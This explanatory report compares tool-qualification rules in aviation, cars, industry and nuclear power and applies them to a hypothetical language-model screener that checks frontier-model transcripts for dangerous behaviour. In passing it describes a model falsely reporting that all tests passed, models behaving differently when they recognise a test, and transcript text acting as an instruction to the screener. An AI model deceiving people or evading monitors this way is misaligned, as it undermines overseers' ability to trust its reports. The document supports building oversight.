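- At TQL-1, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down.

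A condition with ten independent parts needs at least 11 tests for the TQL-1 measure. Trying every combination would take 1,024.

Independence means someone other than the person who did the work evaluates it. At TQL-2, 16 objectives that already applied at TQL-3 need independent evaluation, and TQL-1 extends this requirement to another 11.

Tools used to build or test another tool can need qualification too. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that this applies when the tool being qualified is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies the supporting tool's output. Pothon explains that a supporting tool that could insert an error needs the same level as the tool being qualified, while one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5. DO-330 accepts black-box testing as sufficient for TQL-5 tools and doesn't require the programs used to test them to be qualified, which prevents an endless series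 of tools qualifying tools.

### Two worked examples

Suppose engineers draw the control logic for a Level A system as a diagram, and a code generator turns the diagram into source code. The generator needs qualification because it automates work the applicant would otherwise have to do, it could insert an error, and nobody checks its code against the diagram. Its output is part of the airborne software, so it falls under criterion 1, which at Level A requires TQL-1.

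To qualify the code generator, its developer writes down every translation rule, such as what code an "add" block in the diagram should produce, and shows that the rules are right and that the program follows them. Pothon says that this takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software itself. Once the generator is qualified, the applicant no longer has to check most properties of the generated source code by hand. A few checks remain, including how long the code could take to run in the worst case. The applicant also still has to verify the diagram, because even a perfect generator will turn a wrong diagram into wrong code. Qualification saves effort mainly when engineers generate many versions of the software, since they qualify the generator once but would otherwise have to check the code each time.

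A static analyser examines source code without running it. The simplest kind looks for violations of a coding standard. It needs qualification if nobody repeats the search. It meets criterion 3 because it can only miss an error, and because the applicant claims credit only for the objective about coding standards. It therefore needs TQL-5, even for Level A software. The operational requirements list the rules that the analyser checks. The applicant can verify each requirement by running the analyser on code that breaks the rule and code that follows it.

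More advanced analysers use abstract interpretation, which works out the range of values each variable could have. For example, if a divisor always lies between 1 and 50, division by zero is impossible. An applicant who cites this result only as a check on the code is still under criterion 3. If the applicant also uses it to drop a group of tests, the same analyser meets criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 for Level A or B software, which means the applicant needs a full set of tool requirements.

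Mathematical tools like these had rarely gone through qualification when NASA commissioned a trial in 2014. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes how researchers simulated the process for CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine, and Java PathFinder, a model checker that systematically explores the ways a program could run. The researchers published the resulting documents to help applicants and certification authorities.

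### Classifying the transcript screener

Aviation's rules don't bind AI developers, but other fields can adopt them. EUROCAE's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2012), the European equivalent of DO-330, mentions safety assessment processes in its scope. Pothon says a field adopting DO-330 has to declare it applicable, define its own criteria and decide how these determine the qualification level. Frontier AI developers have not agreed on any such rules, so the following classification uses aviation's.

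The screener needs qualification because nobody checks the transcripts it passes. If it replaces only the reading of transcripts, and the developer carries out every other planned test, it meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5.

Suppose the developer had also planned for specialists to spend two weeks trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, but cancels this because the screener found nothing. The developer is using the clean result to justify cutting a different kind of test, so the screener meets criterion 2. For a system as critical as Level A or B software, the screener would need to be qualified to TQL-4. The cancelled tests might have revealed dangerous behaviour that the screener missed.

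In a third use, the developer trains the next model on the transcripts that the screener passed. The requirements would be stricter still, because the screener's decisions would help determine how that model behaves. Criterion 1 is the closest match, and it could require anything from TQL-4 to TQL-1, depending on how critical the model is.

At TQL-5, the developer would start with the operational requirements. These might state that the screener accepts English conversations of up to 20,000 words from a named set of tests, and that it flags at least 95% of those containing a listed behaviour. The requirements should also state that the surrounding software flags any conversation the model refuses to process. If the screener also writes summaries, the developer could leave them out of the safety case and qualify only the decision to flag or pass. Aviation companies also limit what they qualify,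 and Rapita Systems notes that qualification kits generally don't cover every feature of a tool.

The developer would then fix the model version, prompt and settings, and run the screener on transcripts whose correct labels people had established without it. Validation would be harder, because a person who sees something alarming in a transcript will probably report it even if it isn't on the list of dangerous behaviours, whereas the screener may not. The developer would have to show that working from a list loses nothing that human reading provided, or keep some human reading to make up for the loss. It would also need someone, presumably an outside assessor, to act as the certification authority.

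The analogy leaves out several things that make TQL-5 a sensible standard in aviation, including the reviews and tests that code still faces after it gets past a faulty checker. A dangerous transcript that gets past the screener may face no further check before the model's release. Classifying the screener under criterion 3 because it "only replaces reading" would follow the wording of DO-178C but ignore the reason for its leniency. A developer with no other way to catch the same behaviour should hold the screener to a higher standard than TQL-5 or add a second check.

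Moving up to TQL-4 is not realistic, however, because it requires a description of every function in the tool, and nobody can write one for a language model that responds to almost any text. Like an applicant who can't get the vendor's data, the developer is safest staying at TQL-5 and keeping the specialists' tests.

A developer might be able to cut those tests later. Pothon describes an applicant who qualifies a tool at TQL-5 and records how it performs alongside the other verification work. If some of that work never finds an error, the applicant can use the record to support a claim for TQL-4 and drop that work. The developer could likewise record whether the specialists ever find anything the screener missed. This would take a long time, and a record of no misses would only be convincing if the specialists were good at finding the behaviour the screener looks for.

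AI has no agreed equivalent of aviation's software levels. The level makes no difference under criterion 3, but under criterion 2 it determines whether a tool is assigned TQL-4 or TQL-5. A developer could therefore avoid the stricter TQL-4 requirements just by calling its model less critical.

None of the 14 objectives at TQL-5 sets an error rate. A code checker that handles a rule correctly in well-chosen tests will probably keep doing so, but a language model will miss some share of dangerous transcripts however carefully the developer sets it up. The operational requirements therefore have to state what share is tolerable. A screener that misses 40% of dangerous transcripts could comply if the requirements allow that rate. Whoever validates the requirements against what human readers would have caught would then have to object.

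## How do other industries qualify their toolchains?

In aviation, a tool is exempt from qualification only if later checks cover its output completely. In the car industry, a later check that catches most of a tool's errors can be enough to reduce the qualification the tool needs. Makers of cars, industrial equipment and railway equipment can sometimes also cite a tool's record of past use.

### Tool confidence levels in cars

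The car-safety standard ISO 26262 covers software tools in part 8, clause 11. The carmaker starts by making two judgments about each use of a tool. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if no error in the tool could put a fault into a safety-related product or leave one there undetected. It is TI2 if an error could do so, or if nobody can tell. Tool error detection (TD) expresses how confident the carmaker is that something will prevent or catch the tool's errors. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the grades as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else. The two judgments together determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

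| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 does. The name is confusing because a tool that could do harm can be rated TCL1 without anyone showing that it works. Validas, a German tool-qualification consultancy, advises readers to treat TCL1 as a warning to check the tool's output. Checking by hand can cost more than qualifying the tool.

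ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification:

- Increased confidence from use: the carmaker shows that the tool has a long record of working properly.
- Evaluation of the development process: somebody examines how the vendor built the tool.
- Validation: somebody tests the tool against its requirements.
- Development to a safety standard: the vendor builds the tool under rules like those for safety-critical products.

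ISO 26262 rates each tool qualification method as recommended or highly recommended, depending on the tool confidence level (TCL) and the product's integrity level, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes qualifying a verification tool by one of these methods, validation. The researchers treated the tool as a black box and ran it on a test set, arguing that a subset of the possible cases was enough to establish its accuracy.

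### A compiler with and without back-to-back testing

Suppose a compiler turns a car's braking software into machine code. An error in the compiler could put a fault into the brakes, so the compiler is rated TI2. If nobody tests the compiled program, such an error would probably go unnoticed. The compiler is then rated TD3 and TCL3, and the carmaker has to qualify it.

In back-to-back testing, engineers run the compiled program on the car's processor and run a reference version, such as the model they generated the code from, on an ordinary computer. They give both the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the tests are thorough enough to justify high confidence that they would catch compiler errors, the compiler gets TD1 and TCL1, and the carmaker doesn't have to qualify it. If the tests leave parts of the program unexercised, the engineers may only be able to claim medium confidence,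 which results in TCL2. The definitions contain no percentages, so what counts as "high" is a matter of judgment.

Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, point out that the program that runs tests like these and compares the results must also be compiled. If the same faulty compiler is used, the comparison may go wrong and miss a fault. A second compiler helps only if it is really independent of the first, and compilers from different companies sometimes contain the same bought-in component for reading source code.

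### Judging the chain as a whole

Slotosch and colleagues applied the scheme to 37 tools that a real automotive project used in 136 ways. In the existing process, 11 of the tools needed qualification. After the project added checks and restrictions, only one did. Many of the additions were easy, such as having somebody inspect a log to confirm that the compiler had run with the right options.

The evaluation took an average of two days per tool. Slotosch and colleagues estimate 60 days of work in total for the 25 tools that a simpler method could also classify, compared with 120 days to qualify the 12 tools that the simpler method would have singled out. This probably overstates the saving, because it leaves out the time people spend on the extra checks and assumes that qualifying a tool takes ten days. Most of the researchers also worked for Validas, which developed the software they used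 for the analysis.

The goal is a development process in which the carmaker can be confident that the tools, taken together, neither introduce errors nor miss them. Getting every tool to TCL1 is not the goal, although Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* reports that many people think it is.

If a compiler does not need qualification because back-to-back testing is used to catch its errors, the testing tool needs its own evaluation, since an error in that tool could hide an error in the compiler. Validas similarly suggests that AI training tools can often be TCL1, because later tests would reveal a badly trained model, but that the tools for those tests should be TCL3.

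The transcript screener is one of those later tools. It has TI2 because it could miss dangerous behaviour. If no other check would catch a dangerous transcript that the screener passed, the screener also has TD3 and needs qualification at TCL3. Reading the 150 flagged transcripts doesn't change this. Keeping the specialists' two weeks of tests might justify TD2, but only if the specialists are good at provoking the kinds of behaviour the screener tends to miss.

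### Tool classes in industry and on the railways

IEC 61508 is the general safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, describes its three classes of tool:

- T1 tools produce nothing that could contribute to the program in the finished system. A text editor is an example.
- T2 tools help to test or verify the program. They can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. A static analyser is an example.
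- T3 tools produce something that directly or indirectly becomes part of the program. A compiler is an example.

Tools in T2 and T3 need a specification of their behavior and any limits on their use. A T3 tool also needs evidence, from past use or validation, that it meets its specification. The compiler vendor AbsInt says the requirements of EN 50128, a European railway standard, are mostly the same. Another vendor, AdaCore, offers qualification material for one compiler at T3 for railways and industry and at TCL3 for cars, according to its page *GNAT Pro Assurance guarantees*.

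These classes depend on the kind of tool, regardless of any later checks on its output. The braking software's compiler would be T3 with or without back-to-back testing. The tests would count as a precaution against compiler errors, but the developer would still need evidence that the compiler meets its specification.

EL-Sayed objects that the scheme is too lenient towards T1 tools, which need neither qualification nor a risk analysis even if their errors could affect safety. One of IEC 61508's examples of a T1 tool is a requirements tool that generates no code. By that example, a language model that drafts a hazard analysis could also be T1, although if the draft misses a hazard, the finished system may lack a safety function it needs. The screener fits T2 better because it looks for defects.

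A planned third edition would bring the standard closer to the car scheme. As EL-Sayed described it in 2024, the evidence required would depend partly on where somebody could catch the tool's errors. For a tool that could insert an error into a function at the highest of the four safety integrity levels, the developer would need:

- grade 1 evidence (the least demanding) if a check on the tool's own input or output would catch the error
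- grade 3 if only a check on data derived from them would
- grade 4 if there were no such check.

### When past use counts

A long record of use is convenient evidence because the user already has it. A checklist for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023) accepts it for T3 tools if the tool was used successfully in a similar environment and for similar applications. If the record concerns an earlier version, the developer has to rely more on validation. Every new version needs qualification, though some evidence may carry over if the new version is unlikely to contain new faults. The checklist says developers can't assume that new versions of complex tools, such as compilers, meet this condition.

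One practical way a developer can test a new compiler version is to rebuild an old application with it, rerun the old tests and compare the results with those from the previous compiler. The compiler's own test programs should also resemble the developer's code. For instance, if an application makes heavy use of pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), the test programs should too.

The rules are stricter for software that will run in the finished product. The developer needs records of how many copies are in use, a full fault history and a calculation of the operating hours. EL-Sayed shows how many hours this can take. If software fails on average once every $t_a$ hours, the probability of at least one failure within $t$ hours is

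$$P = 1 - e^{-t/t_a}$$

EL-Sayed takes a million hours as the target for the lowest safety integrity level. Setting $P$ to 0.95 gives $t \approx 3t_a$, so the developer needs three million hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target. A thousand copies running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months. The next level up requires ten times as many hours.

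The calculation assumes that somebody would notice a failure. That is often reasonable for a compiler, because a wrongly compiled program may crash or fail its tests, and users then complain to the vendor. It isn't reasonable for the screener, because nothing visibly breaks when the screener passes a dangerous transcript. Many developers could use it for years without complaint and learn very little about its misses unless somebody also checked the transcripts it passed.

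### What a qualification kit contains

Vendors' qualification kits can save users much of the paperwork. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) lists typical contents, including a description of the tool's functions, instructions, error messages, requirements and test reports. MathWorks' *IEC Certification Kit Supported Standards and Products* adds certificates and assessment reports from the testing company TÜV SÜD, along with recommended ways of working. The safety manual described in Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* comes with an analysis of how the vendor's tool could fail.

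Some certificates spare the user further work. Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing* says the company's programming software needs no additional justification for certain stages of a project. But in general the user remains responsible for qualification, and a certificate may cover only one version of a tool. For example, Electronic Specifier's *HighTec's latest C/C++ compiler achieves ISO 26262* reports a certificate for version 9.1.2.

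As with the aviation kits, the user has to run the vendor's tests locally. The vendor's results only show that the tool worked on the vendor's computers, and the user may have a different operating system or choose different options. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that uses the Clang compiler to check C programs. The paper warns that a different version of Clang, or different settings, could in principle change what a program means, and it leaves users to make sure this doesn't happen.

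Users also have to stay within the limits of the kit. Slotosch and colleagues mention kits that restrict the range of inputs. The test suite in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026), which could serve as a kind of kit, covers only basic features of Simulink, a program for modelling control systems, so a user who relied on other features would need more tests.

### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

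MTU, which makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants, used to rely on a compiler with a good record of past use. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that bugs still turned up occasionally, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its own code. If the vendor stopped supporting that version, MTU could pay the vendor to check whether newly discovered bugs affected it, or pay to qualify a newer version. MTU found neither option satisfactory and switched to CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof that it translates correctly.

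The proof concerns what a program observably does, such as the signals it sends to an engine. If CompCert finishes without reporting an error, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. CompCert translates in 20 steps, and its developers proved that each step preserves the program's behaviour, then combined the proofs. The Coq program checks the whole proof, which is about 100,000 lines long and took six person-years to write.

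The guarantee doesn't cover source programs that break the rules of C, for example by writing past the end of an array. MTU therefore used another tool, Astrée, to show that its code contained no such errors. The proof also leaves out part of the reading of the source file and all of the assembly of the final program. MTU tested the reading stage with a test suite and used another tool, Valex, to compare the finished machine code with CompCert's output. MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex.

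The switch also made the software faster. MTU had turned off the old compiler's optimizations, which rearrange code to make it run faster, partly because they might introduce errors. MTU could turn optimizations on with CompCert, and the estimated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%.

CompCert has still had bugs, a few of which could produce wrong code without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine what users still have to trust, including Coq and the formal descriptions of C and the processor. They cite an estimate that Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but think it highly unlikely that such a bug would accidentally let a faulty translation through. The formal descriptions seem a more practical worry. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions two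 cases where the processor description did not record that an operation overwrote some of the processor's temporary storage, so the proof was valid for a processor that behaved slightly differently from the real one.

The nuclear company Framatome combines CompCert's proof with an independent check on an earlier step. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how engineers draw a reactor's protection logic as a diagram and a generator turns it into C code. A separate verifier then compares the code with the diagram, block by block and connection by connection. The verifier must not share source code with the generator, because the same hidden fault could then affect both. CompCert compiles the code only if the verifier finds no discrepancy.

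In early 2026, CompCert also qualified for use on a computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. The CompCert project calls this the first time an applicant could claim credit under DO-178C for using a compiler. According to the vendor's announcement (Aerospace Innovations, *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*), a proof about the source code can replace some of the tests engineers normally run on the compiled program when they use CompCert.

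Nobody could write a comparable proof for the screener, because it would need an exact definition of dangerous behaviour. But CompCert also contains parts that its developers didn't prove correct. One of them selects which values to keep in the processor's small, fast storage, and a proven part of the compiler checks the selection before using it. This works because checking a selection is much easier than making a good one. Checking the screener's work is no easier than screening, because confirming that a transcript is harmless means reading it again.

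## Which premises of tool qualification fail for a language model?

Engineers who doubt that anyone can qualify a language model often start with its randomness. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, objects that AI results are probabilistic, which doesn't fit the determinism that qualification expects, and wants a human in the loop until the standard changes. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommends tracking every AI output and whether somebody has reviewed it. (Seres works for a company that sells software for this.)

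The case for qualifying an ordinary tool depends on five premises: the task can be fully specified, the same input gives the same output, tests on some inputs support claims about others, engineers can list the ways the tool can fail, and they use the same version they qualified. All five are harder to justify for a language model. Randomness undermines the second premise, but it is probably not the most serious problem.

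### Specifying the task

Testing a tool against its operational requirements won't reveal what those requirements omit. The FAA order that contains the three questions about when a tool needs qualification (FAA, 2003) also calls for a complete set of requirements. For a checking tool, they should cover the functions that the tests verify, the environment where the tool runs, what the tool will not do, and what compensates for those limits. The order dates from the time of DO-178B. Its revision, *Software Approval Guidelines* (FAA, 2018), also covers DO-178C.

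A rule such as "no function may be longer than 200 lines" is easy to specify, but "deceiving the user" is much harder. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes a requirement, as people state it, from its formalization, a version precise enough to check. Competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets the requirement. Approving a formalization settles what the tool will check, but doesn't prove that the formalization captures what people wanted.

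Suppose a model tells a user that all of a program's tests passed, when it ran only half of them. One reader calls this deception and another calls it carelessness. They would agree more often if the developer defined deception as a statement that contradicts the model's written reasoning, but that definition would exclude every lie for which the model wrote down no reasoning.

A reviewer can compare an ordinary checker's code with its requirements. The screener's developer defines deception in the prompt, but what counts as deception in practice depends on how the model responds to that wording. Reading the prompt won't show this, so the developer has to test the screener.

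The best repair is to specify less and state openly what the specification omits. The developer can define each listed behaviour, add borderline examples that people have already decided, give the list a version number and leave everything else to human readers. Tan divided the work this way in a trial on a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft's wing. An AI model wrote a program to generate the spar's geometry. The program had to pass 23 automatic checks, and an engineer judged whatever the checks didn't cover. It passed all 23 at the first attempt. Tan, the paper's only author, ran the trial on a single part, so it shows that engineers can divide the work this way but not how often the result would be good.

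### Getting the same output twice

If a tool always gives the same output for the same input, one test of that input is enough. DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that gave the same output whenever the input and the environment were the same. A research report for the FAA found a great deal of confusion about this rule. Engineers didn't know how to demonstrate determinism for a program running on an ordinary networked computer. One vendor cited the over 6,000 designs that customers had built with its tool, which had tested determinism "only implicitly". Most applicants admitted that they didn't usually raise the subject.

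Under a looser reading in the FAA's order, a tool's output may vary if the applicant can show that every possible variation is correct. For example, a drawing tool might store its entries in a sequence the user can't control, which changes the output file but not its meaning. The strict reading still applies to tools that affect the final program on the aircraft.

Some of the screener's variation would be acceptable under the looser reading. If the screener flags a dangerous transcript on every run and only words its reason differently, all of its outputs are correct. But if it passes the transcript on some runs, those outputs are wrong, and the variation is unacceptable even under the looser reading.

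A developer can remove most of this variation by keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and always choosing the most likely token, but the tool may still miss as many dangerous transcripts as before. Suppose the screener has a 60% chance of flagging each of five dangerous transcripts and a 40% chance of flagging each of another five. With random sampling, it catches five of the ten on average. If it always gives the more likely verdict, it catches the first five every time and never catches the other five.

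Randomness can even be useful here. If the developer runs the random screener three times and flags a transcript when any run flags it, the chance of catching it rises from 60% to 94%, or from 40% to 78%. On average, the screener catches between eight and nine of the ten. Repetition also raises more false alarms, and it does little to catch a transcript that the screener passes on almost every run.

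Tan's warning about conventional tools, that "repeatability is not validation", therefore applies to language models too. Some people in aviation preferred to ask for predictability instead of determinism, and the research report for the FAA supported this idea because engineers could measure predictability. That criterion would suit language models better, though someone would still have to decide how predictable a tool needs to be.

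### Generalising from tests

A couple of tests can be enough for a coding rule because the same lines of code apply the rule to every function, and the tester can group inputs that the program handles the same way. Some developers of code generators make such testing easier by keeping the output simple. The research report for the FAA describes generated code that is a plain sequence of calls to a hand-written, fully verified library.

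The screener's inputs don't fall into known groups like these. Nobody can identify the part of the model that recognizes deception and show that it works equally well in conversations about tax and about medicine. Small changes can also have large effects. In the car-industry study by Wu and colleagues, telling models to write out their reasoning first nearly tripled the rate at which they dismissed real hazards. Seres warns that a model can lose track of key information in a very long prompt, so good results on short transcripts might be weak evidence of how the screener performs on long ones.

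The usual repair is statistical. The developer stops trying to identify groups of inputs and tests the tool on a random sample from a defined population. Tan lists the conditions for relying on the result:

- The developer declares which population of inputs the result applies to.
- The version of the model stays fixed.
- A trusted procedure supplies the correct answers for the sample.
- The sample and the later inputs really come from the declared population.
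- Somebody watches for changes in that population.

The result then applies to the population as a whole and doesn't show that any particular answer is right. The developer has to repeat the work after a material change in the model or the population. Tan doesn't allow a statistical guarantee for a one-off decision, because there is no recurring population to sample.

The screener will be used on a new frontier model, but the labelled transcripts come mostly from older models, so they may not represent the population it will screen. If the new model deceives people in a new way, the old transcripts can't show whether the screener would detect it. The developer could label some of the new model's transcripts, but dangerous ones may be too rare to find this way. If 20 of the 10,000 are dangerous, a random sample of 500 will contain only one on average.

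Rarity also makes Tan's error measure unsuitable for the screener. Tan limits the share of wrong answers among those that people accept. A screener that passed all 10,000 transcripts would be wrong about 20 of them, or 0.2%, so it would meet a 1% limit without catching anything. The developer has to limit the share of dangerous transcripts that the screener misses instead, which requires many dangerous transcripts. Most will have to be staged, but staged transcripts may not resemble natural ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The generalisation problem is therefore harder to fix than randomness, because no setting will remove it.

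### Listing the ways to fail

Slotosch and colleagues could match each tool's potential errors with countermeasures because engineers can foresee errors such as running a compiler with the wrong option. DO-330 also provides for failures that nobody has listed. According to Pothon, the developer of a tool at the higher qualification levels can define a general response to abnormal conditions and add tests to show that it works. A code generator, for example, could respond by producing no code.

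Language models often fail when no abnormal condition is present. Seres gives the example of an engineer who asks a model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test needs a correct temperature to compare with the function's output, but the generated test gets that temperature by calling the same function, so it can never fail. Few engineers would have listed this failure in advance, and anyone who saw only the test results would see no sign of a problem.

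Listing the screener's failures by effect is more practical than listing them by cause. The screener can pass a dangerous transcript, flag a harmless one, give a wrong reason or return no usable verdict. The developer can extend the rule about refusals to all missing verdicts by having the surrounding software treat a transcript as flagged unless the model has received all of it and returned a properly formed "pass". This also covers crashes, cut-off transcripts and other faults that leave a visible trace. A wrong pass looks the same as a correct one and could have many causes, including text in the transcript that the model follows as an instruction, so the developer has to measure how often wrong passes happen.

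*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes using conventional tools to check the output of AI tools. For car software, AI tools would design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Static analysis and code coverage measurements would then check the results, so that people rarely need to intervene. Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical, and nobody has practical experience with it yet. Coverage measurements could miss a fault like the one in Seres's test, because a test that compares a function with itself still runs the function's code and could achieve full coverage. Conventional checks would help the screener even less, since no ordinary program can recognize deception in a transcript.

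### Keeping the qualified version

Test results apply only to the tested tool. According to Pothon, an applicant can reuse a qualification unchanged only if the tool version, operational requirements and environment are the same, and the new project needs the same or a lower qualification level. If the tool has changed, an impact analysis identifies what to verify again.

Impact analysis is practical for ordinary software because engineers can trace the effects of a change. If a vendor rewrites the code for one rule and no other rule uses that code, the earlier test results for the other rules are still valid. Further training can change weights throughout a language model, so a change meant to make the model more polite could also affect which transcripts it flags. The developer would have to test the screener again to find out.

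Besides the model, the qualified item includes the prompt, the sampling settings, the surrounding code and any retrieval sources, which are documents that the software looks up and adds to the prompt. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, applies DO-330's approach to prompts and similar documents as part of a framework that he is promoting. Each document would list the events that end its validity, and after such an event the user would have to show that the document still holds. One of his examples is an update to the retrieval sources that exceeds a set size. It is right to require this proof from the user, but size is a poor trigger, because one new document that describes a dangerous behaviour as acceptable could change many verdicts.

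Many developers use a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor could replace the model without announcing it or changing its name. The developer would then be using an unqualified tool, because the qualification tests were run on the old model. The new model might be better on average and still miss some behaviour that the old one caught. If the update comes halfway through the 10,000 transcripts, the developer doesn't know which of the tool's passes are supported by the tests, and it can't analyse the impact of a change it doesn't know about.

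The safest arrangement is for the developer to run its own copy of the model. The next safest is a contract for a fixed version, with notice before the vendor withdraws it. A developer with neither can add the same reference transcripts to every batch and watch for changes in the results, but counting errors is a weak test of whether the model has changed. If an update raises the screener's miss rate on dangerous transcripts from 5% to 10%, the average number of misses among 50 dangerous reference transcripts rises from 2.5 to 5. But the old model would miss five or more about one time in ten by chance.

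Repeatable settings help much more with detecting updates. If the screener normally gives almost identical answers to the reference transcripts, a sudden change in the wording of those answers is a sign that the screener has been updated, even if every verdict stays the same. The developer should then stop screening and recheck everything screened since the last batch for which the reference answers matched.

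A reasonable set of triggers for requalifying the screener would be:

| What changes | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| The model, including a compressed copy of it | Repeats the whole qualification test |
| The prompt or sampling settings | Repeats the whole qualification test |
| Retrieval sources | Repeats the tests whose prompts would now differ, or all of them if the change is widespread |
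| Surrounding code | Tests the code, and repeats the whole qualification test if the model would receive different text |
| The hardware or software that runs the model | Compares answers on the reference transcripts, and repeats the whole test if verdicts differ |
| The frontier model under test, or the kind of test | Checks whether the reference set still represents the transcripts, and adds cases if it doesn't |
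| The use of the result, such as cancelling the specialists' tests | Decides the qualification level again |
| Knowledge of the screener's faults, after somebody finds a wrong pass | Investigates the cause and rereads similar transcripts |

Repeating the whole test takes less work than it might seem, because people have already labelled the reference transcripts. But a developer who adjusts the prompt until the results look good has fitted the screener to those transcripts. Tan notes that the statistics change when somebody uses the same data to choose a setting and to test it. The developer should therefore keep part of the reference set unused until the prompt is final.

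### Draft operational requirements for the screener

A first draft could follow the FAA's list of contents. The numbers are only examples.

1. Use: the screener replaces a person's first reading of each transcript. The safety case relies on its passes. People read every transcript it flags.
2. Inputs: complete English conversations of up to 20,000 words, from the named set of tests.
3. Task: the screener returns "flag" if a transcript contains any behaviour on version 1 of the list, and otherwise "pass". The list defines each behaviour and includes borderline examples that people have decided.
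4. Performance: for each listed behaviour, the screener flags at least 95% of the transcripts that contain it.
5. Failures: the surrounding software treats a transcript as flagged if the model refuses it, receives only part of it or returns anything other than a valid verdict.
6. Configuration: the developer records the exact model, prompt, settings and code with every verdict. The screener uses no retrieval sources.
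7. Changes: the software runs 100 reference transcripts before and after each batch. If the answers differ from the recorded ones by more than the usual variation, the batch doesn't count as evidence until the developer has found the cause.
8. Exclusions: the screener does not cover the following, and the developer makes up for each as stated.
   - Dangerous behaviour that is not on the list: people read a random sample of the passed transcripts in full.
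   - Other languages, images, longer conversations and the logs of agents: people read these themselves.
   - Patterns that appear only across several transcripts: specialists look for these separately.
   - Actions that the transcript doesn't record: the developer checks the test environment's own logs.
   - The screener's written reasons and summaries: nobody cites these in the safety case.

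## What have regulators decided about AI tools that produce evidence?

Regulators have published a lot about AI, but very little of it settles whether anyone may rely on an AI tool's output as evidence. The clearest decisions are in medicine, where in 2025 the European and American drug regulators each qualified an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in clinical trials. The main documents from aviation, industrial safety and nuclear power are drafts, statements of approach and consultants' advice.

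### Aviation: a stated approach and several drafts

In a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained when an approved organisation should have to qualify an AI tool. The tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

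This is close to the test in DO-178C, so the screener would again need qualification because nobody checks what it passes. The paper describes an approach and has no legal force. It doesn't explain how to qualify a language model.

EASA writes in the paper that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and it wants evidence about how developers collected and labelled the data. This remark concerns AI systems in general, but if EASA also applied it to tools, qualification would be harder because the black-box testing that is enough at TQL-5 would no longer be enough for an AI tool. A developer that rents a language model from a vendor would probably be unable to supply the extra evidence.

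Three other aviation documents are unfinished:

- NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on November 10, 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.
- Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, its technical guidance on AI, came out on June 3, 2026, and the agency took comments until August 12. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists the additions as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which no person may be present during the operation. Tools that produce evidence are not on that list, although Charrier refers to the draft in workshop slides on AI tooling.
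- ED-324, also known as ARP6983, is a joint project of EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering society. Their working groups published a statement of concerns about AI in safety-related aviation systems in 2021. In June 2026, Charrier gave the planned publication date as the end of the year.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024) was binding only on the agency's own staff and contractors. It prohibited them from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, and it required human review of everything the AI produced. The rule took effect on October 3, 2024, with a cancellation date one year later.

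The notice made no exception for well-tested tools, so an FAA employee could not have cited the screener's clean result. The review requirement would also have removed most of the saving. The rule never applied to companies seeking FAA approval, but it suggests how an authority might react to a safety case that cites a language model's verdict directly.

### Industrial and nuclear safety: guidance without a ruling

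The main international document on AI in industrial equipment is ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing safety standards can cover it, and into usage levels by its final impact on the system. It gives a rough risk for each combination of class and usage level.

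Its stated purpose is to help developers use AI inside a safety function, such as one that stops a machine when someone gets too close. A tool that only produces evidence is a different case, but many of the difficulties are the same. The report's list of verification problems includes the lack of an advance specification, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift over time. These problems overlap heavily with the premises that fail for a language model.

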